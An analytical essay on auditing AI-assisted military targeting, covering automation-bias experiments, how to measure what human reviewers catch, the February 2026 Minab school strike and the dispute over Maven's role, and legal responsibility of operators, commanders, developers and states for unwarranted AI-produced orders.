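This is a fair reply to anyone who demands from software an explanation that people can't give either. But London's argument relies on the trials. If nobody had tested a drug, its opacity would be a reason not to prescribe it. Anyone who defends an unexplained order by citing the system's reliability therefore needs to know its error rate in the field, for this version and this kind of target. If unresolved cases leave that rate anywhere between 6 and 46 percent, as in the earlier example, we can't say whether the defence succeeds. The opacity of human judgment doesn't supply the missing rate, and at most shows that armies should have measured their analysts' error rates too.

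Stated reasons matter more when the error rate is unknown, because an officer can check them in the case before him. They help only if they faithfully report what the order was based on. If it was based on the 2016 entry but the report mentions only trucks, the officer will examine the trucks instead of looking for a newer entry.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that soldiers with good character, practical judgment and trained intuition can use opaque systems responsibly if they have a minimum of knowledge about how the systems work. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but someone reviews the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy.

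The example works because the reviewer can interpret the video without the software. A reviewer who has only a score computed from phone records has nothing comparable to look at, however good his judgment. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that people in the loop may lack the understanding, the speed or the state of mind to intervene. An army can count how many false nominations its reviewers catch, even if good judgment can't be reduced to rules, as Wood and Rebera believe.

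### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested it in a security setting through a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it.

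In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

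In the easier rounds, participants could see everything they needed to answer correctly. When the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these seem to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those with correct advice.

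Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Several other explanations are possible. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and had higher practice scores (77 percent correct against 52). The adjustment covers practice scores but can't remove every difference between the groups. A wrong answer also had no consequences.

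The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures don't measure the share of false nominations that a military reviewer would approve. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so following it meant changing their minds. A reviewer in a targeting cell usually sees the nomination first and only has to agree. The experiment also doesn't count people who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, but a reviewer who misreads an image the same way as the software will approve a false nomination.

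One result may be less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but these cadets were responding to a label. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. Officers would presumably respond the same way when their superiors vouch for software that nobody has measured.

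Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on software when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. They also draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to argue that the best remedy is to have people verify outputs independently. They add that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust. A fluent rationale that doesn't reflect how the system reached its output could therefore leave a reviewer worse off than no rationale.

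People also reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, writing that its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system had the correct altitude while crew members reported a false one. Either way, a high rate of overruling the software does not in itself show good review.

### What review removes

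Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are false. What reviewers achieve depends on how many of the 100 they catch:

| Reviewers | Nominations rejected | Orders approved | False orders among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% of false nominations, approve every correct one | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Catch 5% of false nominations, approve every correct one | 5 | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
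| Reject one nomination in five at random | 200 | 800 | 80 | 10% |

In all three cases a human approved every order, so the fact of approval tells an auditor almost nothing about the error rate. If *e* is the share of nominations that are false and *c* is the share of these that reviewers catch, and they approve every correct nomination, then:

```
error rate after review = e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c)
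```

The formula also shows that improving the software can lead to a higher error rate after review. If the share of nominations that are false falls from 10 to 5 percent, but reviewers come to trust the software and catch only 40 percent of the false ones instead of 80, the error rate after review rises from 2.2 to 3.1 percent.

A second approver helps only if he does his own checking. Two reviewers who each independently catch 80 percent of false nominations would miss only 4 of the 100, lowering the error rate from 2.2 percent to 0.4 percent. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the rate stays at 2.2 percent.

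### Checking the reviewers

The override rate, the share of nominations that reviewers reject, is easy to calculate from complete logs but hard to interpret. In the table, the reviewers who achieved nothing have the highest override rate. A low rate may mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the software is rarely wrong.

The rejection rate is more useful when combined with an estimate of how many nominations were false. If reviewers rejected 0.5 percent of all nominations and 10 percent were false, they caught at most 5 percent of the false ones, even if every rejection was justified. An auditor can calculate this ceiling without examining the reviews. To learn how many false nominations the reviewers actually caught, the auditor can check the rejected ones or use planted test cases.

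The time spent on each target also limits how much a reviewer can have checked. A reviewer who had a file open for 20 seconds can't have watched ten minutes of drone video. Israeli officers described checks of about that length for Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think reports of reviewers having only seconds were probably incorrect. Logs of when each file was opened and approved would help settle the matter. They would need careful reading, because an officer may approve a target in seconds after someone else has studied it, and a file may stay open for an hour while the reviewer is away. Comparing files with each other is more informative. If reviewers spend as little time on files with a warning about an old database entry as on files without one, the warning probably isn't changing what they do.

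Responsible Statecraft claims that people cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. That depends on how many people are checking. At half an hour per target, 42 analysts on 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. But armies buy these systems partly to need fewer people. According to CSIS, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Twenty people working the same shifts would have about 14 minutes per target if they did nothing else.

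Approval can require very little of a person. Palantir representatives told Janes in May 2026 that an army can automate parts of the company's software to the point where a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval by phone or tablet. A log of the tap would not show what the soldier had checked. Human confirmations also differ in what they confirm. An analyst who validates the label "truck" in Maven has confirmed that the object is a truck, not that it belongs to the enemy.

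A blind second review is better evidence of what approval added. The auditor takes 200 approved targets at random, mixes them with buildings that the software did not flag, and gives the files to new analysts without the software's score, its reasons or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the new analysts reject 36 of the 200, and investigators establish that 15 of these were not lawful targets and that the analysts were wrong about the other 21. The original review then let through at least 15 false nominations, or 7.5 percent of the sample, and possibly more, because both reviews could have missed the same errors.

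To learn how much the software's nominations influence reviewers, the auditor can randomly assign analysts to two groups that review the same 200 files, one with the nominations and one without. If the group that sees the nominations rejects only 6 targets while the blind group rejects 36, seeing them probably leads analysts to approve targets they would otherwise have rejected. Whether that is harmful depends on how many of those targets were lawful.

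Reviewers could also record their own answer before seeing the software's output, as the participants in the aircraft experiment did. Suppose they review 500 files and change 40 answers after seeing the output. If later checks find that 30 of the changes corrected a mistake and 10 introduced one, the software improved their judgment overall. Recording an answer first takes more time than agreeing with a nomination, so a staff might do it only for a random sample of targets and for those where a strike would most endanger civilians.

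Blind analysts who consult the same faulty database as the software will still miss its errors, so some of them need to work from other evidence, such as recent images of a building or a school's own website.

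## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during classes. The school is next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, which the United States also struck that day. According to Hindustan Times, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half. They used the Maven Smart System in this campaign, which makes Minab a natural case for an audit, but nearly everything outsiders know about the US side comes from unnamed officials.

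Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. The most detailed is the final toll of 156 that Minab's prosecutor gave in April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The prosecutor counted 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic, and the unborn child of a teacher. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), citing Iran's Press TV, also gives 123 children but 168 dead in total. Other Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. UN experts at first spoke of at least 165 schoolgirls, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack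 as war crime*, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutor's count of 73 boys.

Outsiders had little chance to check these figures at the time. Iran had shut down the internet, so Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or families and relied on people outside the country who knew the town.

The evidence that the missiles were American is much stronger. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and The New York Times (2026) verified a video of one hitting the base next to the school. Munitions experts who examined images of fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike. Four days later, The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. In October, the administration had still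 not admitted to the attack, according to DeCamp.

### How the school stayed on the target list

According to the preliminary finding, the strike was a targeting mistake, not a stray missile. Officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the building as a military target.

The label had once been right. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the site had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that, according to lawyers for the victims' families, the school opened there in September 2015. The school also had an online presence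 for years.

In 2019, a US analyst noticed the changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that staff kept "revalidating" the school as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns.

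These reviews may be harder to excuse than the lost note. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If that is right, they dated from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and would have shown much of what the analyst saw, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. Reviewers may have seen the fence and the entrances and taken them for parts of a base because the entry listed the site as one.

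The CNN reporter Zachary Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that key databases displayed alerts that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts, he writes, and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly called for the old intelligence to be re-verified. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

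It is unclear whether the staff did the other available checks. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look again at the file for a target chosen in advance in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new images. US doctrine also includes "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether Central Command vetted the target.

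Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. That could explain a careless final check, but not why the entry had been wrong for about ten years.

### The dispute over AI's role

In March, US officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other software were to blame. The officials thought this unlikely and described the mistake as a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, similarly blamed the people who compile lists of targets years before a conflict. They thought the base, a fixed site, had probably been on such a list for a long time, whereas the military mostly uses AI to help find unknown or moving targets.

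An older case supports them. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the resulting strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. That error happened without AI, and the Minab error looks much like it.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But a search would have helped only if software had run it and someone had acted on the result. The US military already had Maven and Claude when it struck the school, and no published account mentions such a search.

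In September, Bloomberg published a different account from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. According to Hindustan Times' summary, the officials said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. They also cited faulty intelligence, old imagery and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

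Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true even if Bloomberg's sources are right, since people can rely on software for a check it was never designed to make. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These tools suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't show that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

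Bloomberg's sources support the claim that people expected AI to catch the error, but not the claim that AI chose the target. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign, but there is no public evidence that the school was one of them.

AI may also have had a role between these two. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have taken in the old label and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". The software might also have ranked the building among the first day's targets or matched it with a Tomahawk. AI would then have selected the timing or the means, and the strike would count as an AI-produced order even though people had put the building on the list. If Maven did neither and only displayed the target, Minab was a conventional error in an AI-assisted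 campaign.

The reports by CNN and Bloomberg are also hard to reconcile. If the platform with the warnings was Maven, the people who expected it to flag old data were right, and the failure was that commanders bypassed the flags. If the warnings were in a different program and Maven did not display them, officers using Maven may have taken the absence of a warning to mean the data were current. The published reports don't establish which of these happened. In the first case, the army should make the warnings harder to bypass, and in the second it should make them appear in Maven.

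### Evidence that could settle it

An auditor with access to the military's files could test the two main claims against records that may already exist:

| Record | Supports "AI chose the target" | Supports "people expected AI to catch the error" |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the target list | The school first appears after Maven nominated it | Analysts had listed the building before Maven existed |
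| Maven's log for the building | The software proposed it from images or other data | The software copied it from the database |
| The operators' screens | A recommendation to strike this building | No warning about the entry's age, and no search for a newer image |
| Manuals and training material | Little bearing | A statement that Maven checks whether data are current |

The public evidence on the first row favours the right-hand column. The label dates from when the building belonged to the base, which it no longer did by 2016. The Pentagon founded Project Maven only in 2017, so Maven can't have created the label. Maven could still have picked this entry out of thousands for the opening strikes, and the second and third rows would help establish whether it did.

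The auditor could also run a preserved copy of the software on the same file with only the entry's date changed. Suppose it ranks the building fourth among the naval targets and shows the same display whether the entry is dated 2013 or 2026. The software would then have ignored the entry's age, and anyone who relied on it to account for age was mistaken. If the newer date removed a warning from the screen, the auditor would know that Maven had been able to display one.

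Proof that Maven failed to warn anyone would not be enough to prove over-reliance, because the staff might have skipped the check without Maven. In a hypothetical example, an auditor finds 300 entries in the war plans that were more than five years old, of which staff prepared half in Maven and half in older software. They looked for a recent image in 30 of the 150 Maven cases (20 percent) and 90 of the other 150 (60 percent). That difference would suggest that people checked less because they trusted Maven, but the evidence would be weaker if the Maven cases were also the urgent ones.

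Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, and their testimony can fill some gaps. But an officer who skipped a check has a reason to say that he trusted the software, and Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data. Some of the former officials who spoke to Albergotti worked on targeting or on Maven, so they may have a stake too. Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, doesn't clearly take either side. He warned of relying too much on machine outputs in an interview with Semafor, where Albergotti is an editor, and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

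### The investigations

After a strike, the US military carries out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and that they indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, although his sources said it almost always begins soon after such a notable strike.

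Cohen's sources disagree about why the military went without the review. A US official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source said they could have, and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025, a DIA review of the same type had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The Minab review could have served as evidence for the investigation. Central Command also restricted access to what investigators learned from the interviews, although this information might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

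The Pentagon gave the independent investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. The official who defended the delay told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Two dozen Democratic senators replied in effect that this was no reason to withhold an unclassified account. In his letter of 24 July, Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the list, what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a doubtful target, and who still had to approve the report. He gave Hegseth until 14 August to answer.

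Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike. He also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report", and suggested without evidence that an image of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and, separately, in Lamerd. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, the mission cited the failure to take feasible precautions to verify the school's status. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

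Lawyers had already disagreed about whether such a failure could be a war crime. Just Security argued in March that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. Amnesty International (2026) argued the same month that the strike might amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack. Both wrote before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. That report would strengthen the case for recklessness if the warnings were specific enough, but it is not evidence that anyone knew the building was a school.

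In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon personnel that the investigation's report would come out after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said it was ongoing. No final decision had been made on when to publish.

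As of 4 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), a legal analysis from 17 November, still had to rely on the available evidence. The Army had by then briefed families on its investigation of an Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted document of nearly 400 pages, which the Army has also not published. The Minab inquiry probably involves more agencies and more secrets, but the Kuwait case shows that the military can share findings with the people most affected without publishing everything.

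On 22 November, Sputnik reported an Iranian vice president's claim that his government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries. Two days later, a court in Tehran heard a lawsuit by victims' families against the US government. The judge had visited the site, and court-appointed experts had examined it. The families' lawyers presented enrolment records, and a technical expert testified that a barcode linked the debris to a US tracking system. No one appeared for the defendants, so nobody challenged this evidence in court.

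### Which audit questions the public record answers

The school was not in fact a lawful target. Satellite images, the school's online presence and the preliminary US finding all support this, and the most important of these don't depend on Iran's word. Human Rights Watch (2026) also verified and analysed 14 videos and photographs taken just after the strike or during the rescue. There is no published evidence that anyone was using the building for military purposes that day. Being next to a base did not make the school a military objective, although Amnesty International has called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

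The public record only partly shows whether the decision to strike was reasonable. The missiles hit a fixed building about an hour after the campaign began, so the decision was not made in seconds by a crew defending itself. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of such old data with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, since unclassified images showed the school. As calculated earlier, 42 analysts can check 1,000 targets in a day if they spend half an hour on each, and half an hour is ample time to look at a recent image and search the web. Unless something unreported prevented such a check, the staff as a whole failed to take a feasible precaution.

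Judging any one person is harder because outsiders don't know which commanders saw the warnings, or whether a warning named this building or covered hundreds of entries at once. An officer who never saw a warning and received an entry that others had revalidated several times might have acted reasonably. A commander who knew that the entry was years old and approved the strike to save time would have a much weaker defence.

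Attackers must suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which raises the question of whether the later missiles should have been stopped. Bloomberg's sources counted two missiles on the school, while Just Security counted three and survivors told the Tehran court of three blasts. According to Just Security, the principal had time after the first missile to move pupils into a prayer room and call their parents, and the second missile hit that room. The expert in Tehran testified that a Tomahawk can switch targets in flight. It isn't publicly known whether anyone on the US side was watching the school between the impacts, or could have recognised it as a school.

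The public record doesn't show how reliable the procedure was. One confirmed false nomination among roughly 1,000 targets means the first day's error rate was at least about 0.1 percent, but its upper limit is unknown because no one has published checks of the other targets. Cohen's sources say commanders also approved other strikes despite warnings about old intelligence. An auditor should examine every target with such a warning, including those that drew no complaints, and then check a random sample of the rest.

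## Who is responsible for an unwarranted order

At Minab, the staff as a whole seems to have failed to take a feasible precaution, but outsiders can't yet say which person failed. The same problem would arise with most unwarranted AI-produced orders. An operator approved the strike, a commander put the system into use, a company built it, and a state employed the operator and commander and paid the company. A criminal court judges individuals, so it needs evidence of what each one knew, but a state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty.

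The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapon systems (AWS) or other AI targeting systems. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases.

| Who | What someone must prove | What an audit would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who approved the strike | He meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, consciously took an unjustified risk of doing so | What his screen showed, which warnings he saw, how long he looked |
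| Commander who fielded the system | The same about himself, or that he failed to stop crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about | Test reports and complaints that reached him, requests for testing that he refused |
| Developer | For a crime, guilty knowledge or purpose; for damages, usually a defect that caused the harm | Reruns that isolate the defect, and what the company told the army |
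| State | Its forces broke a rule such as the duty to verify targets | Which checks were feasible and whether anyone did them |
| State, under the proposed "war torts" | Its forces caused serious harm to civilians | Who fired, who was hurt |

### The operator's state of mind

An operator who approves a strike on a school commits a war crime only if he had the required state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. An operator who sincerely believes the school is a barracks doesn't intend to attack civilians, even if he was careless.

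Recklessness falls between intent and negligence, and courts disagree about whether it is enough for a war crime. A reckless person knows that there is a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that reckless attacks on civilians can be war crimes but merely negligent ones can't. ICC judges have mostly read their court's stricter statute as excluding recklessness unless a particular crime provides for it. Bo expects cases involving AI to make courts focus less on direct intent and more on which risks the user could foresee and understand.

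US practice has leaned towards requiring intent for a war crime. According to law professor Rebecca Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), US forces killed at least 42 people when they attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. US military law can also punish officers for neglecting their duties, which is easier to prove but carries a far lighter penalty and far less stigma than a war crime.

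An unknown error rate helps the operator's defence. If he knew that 40 percent of the software's nominations were false and approved one without checking it, he consciously took a large risk. If nobody told him a figure, he can say that he trusted the system, and a prosecutor must prove that he knew of the risk in some other way, such as by showing that he dismissed a warning.

Even a known error rate would not be enough on its own to show that a commander intended an unlawful strike. Suppose he knows that 10 percent of target nominations are false and orders 50 strikes without further checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 targets are lawful is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, so he can be practically certain that at least one is unlawful. The ICC's statute treats a person as intending a consequence if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events,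 and a prosecutor might argue that the commander therefore intended the unlawful strike. But an army with an error rate of only 1 percent is almost as certain to make a mistake somewhere in 500 strikes, and hardly anyone would call every commander of a long campaign a war criminal on that basis. The prosecutor would have to show something more, such as a high error rate together with an easy check that the commander chose to skip.

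The operator may also get too much of the blame. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that control had shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target may make mistakes that others made almost inevitable by how they designed his job. An auditor who examines only the officer's final decision will miss the people who set that pace.

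### The commander and the "should have known" test

A commander can be directly guilty if he orders an attack with the required state of mind. He can also be guilty through command responsibility. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces this doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. A US military commission convicted him of failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines.

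Under the modern doctrine, a prosecutor must prove that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed crimes, that the commander knew or should have known of them, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The ICC's version also requires that the crimes result from his failure to exercise proper control.

This doctrine fits AI-produced orders badly. If the operator made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, so the commander had no crime to prevent. The software can't count as the subordinate either, because a machine can't commit a crime. The doctrine would fit better if operators routinely approved targets they knew to be doubtful, the court accepted such recklessness as enough for a crime, and the commander had heard about it and done nothing.

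A commander may never have had the error rate measured. Whether they should have known it anyway depends partly on the court. ICC judges in the *Bemba* case held in 2009 that "should have known" imposes an active duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing, whatever information they already have. Other arguments also support a duty to find out. The Hostages tribunal expected a general with incomplete reports to demand better ones. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, so no commander can call it an unusual risk. Blycha and colleagues point out that civil law requires a person to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They conclude that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so it does not excuse the organisation that deployed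 the agent.

But the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal took a narrower view in the 2001 *Čelebići* case, holding that a superior is liable only if he had information that put him on notice, not merely because he neglected to acquire it. Both courts were also writing about crimes by troops, not the statistics of a tool. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross objects to stretching recklessness to cover an officer who uses an autonomous system. It argues that few would call the officer a principal in the crime if he had sent a soldier who then fired at the wrong person, and that it is hard to see why he should be guiltier for choosing a machine that may fail less often. The officer could add that even a diligent test might not have predicted the error rate in the field.

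His ignorance of the field error rate can be excusable, since the rate may have been impossible to establish before the war. But he could have learned with one phone call that nobody had measured it, and could then have ordered a test or required more checks on each target. Failing to do this is good evidence of negligence, but it falls short of recklessness unless he also had reason to think the rate was high.

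Under the *Čelebići* reading, a commander who cares mainly about his own legal safety has reason to avoid commissioning a test, because a bad result would put him on notice. Under the *Bemba* reading, avoiding the test itself puts him at legal risk. An audit can help a court deal with a commander who avoids testing to protect himself by documenting who proposed testing, what it would have cost, and who turned it down.

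### The developer

A programmer is usually even harder to convict than a commander. He may have finished his work years before the strike, and other people chose the data, the threshold and the target. Prosecutors must normally show that he knew his work would help to commit a crime and, under the ICC's rules on assisting a crime, that he acted for that purpose. Bo adds that courts would probably decide whether the programmer caused the crime by what he could foresee, and that with some opaque models it may be impossible to trace the cause.

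Civil claims for damages don't require a guilty mind. An article on the website Rethinking SLIC suggests that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, might be used against programmers and manufacturers. In the United States, however, a rule that the Supreme Court set in 1988 gives military suppliers strong protection. A contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Because the contractor has to warn only of dangers it knew about, a company that never measured its software's field error rate has no rate to disclose.

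US law can also block lawsuits over a strike. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that US law bars claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime and that this protects the contractors too. Crootof writes that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects instead.

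An army could avoid part of this problem by contract. If the contract set a maximum rate of false nominations under agreed conditions and required the supplier to report failures, the army would have a claim against the supplier when the product exceeded that rate. The contract would also make it much easier to decide who was responsible for a check like the one in dispute at Minab, where Palantir denies that identifying faulty intelligence was its job.

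### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for what certain machines do, however good the evidence. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can any longer predict what it will do. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

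Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. As Schieman summarises the argument, nobody could justly be held accountable if such a weapon committed a war crime, because the engineers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, the commander didn't make the choice, and punishment means nothing to a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the same gap where a person relies on an algorithm and so lacks the guilty mind, which extends the argument to decision-support systems.

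The argument is strongest for a weapon that learns in the field and picks its own targets, and weaker for the systems in this audit. Nothing about a ten-year-old database entry is unpredictable, and people can usually decide whether to test software, how many analysts to assign and how low to set the threshold. When an error rate is unknown because nobody tried to measure it, someone had control over whether it was measured, even if nobody could have predicted the particular strike.

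Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, rejects the argument on other grounds. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that fear, fatigue and bias make human soldiers worse at following the law of war than their defenders assume. Accidents by human soldiers also go unpunished. As Bo quotes him, a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks a responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists.

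Software can reduce the number of unpunished errors and still raise the share of errors that go unpunished. Suppose a staff without software gives 1,000 orders, of which 50 are wrong, and prosecutors could prove a crime in five of those cases, leaving 45 errors for which no one can be punished. With software, the staff gives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are wrong, and no one can be punished for any of them. Unpunished errors fall from 45 to 20, while their share of all errors rises from 90 to 100 percent. Most civilians would prefer the staff with software. But if the software also lets the staff give 5,000 orders, the same error rate produces 100 unpunished errors.

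Bo replies that the existing gap is no excuse for another. She thinks armies too often call failures "mistakes" when they are built into the way armies choose targets. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians "while everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The commander believes the intelligence was good, and the analyst believes the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate. AI adds more people to this chain, including those who label the training data.

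Bo also doubts that the comparison is possible. Like Woodcock and Dorsey, she thinks many errors come from people and software together, and she notes that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that the missing statistics are a legitimate concern and that armies will often combine people with machines. But he argues that psychologists have studied human decisions under stress well enough to indicate how soldiers err, and that poor data and unrealistic training affect soldiers as much as software. He also asks what moral objection there is to using machines if they kill fewer civilians.

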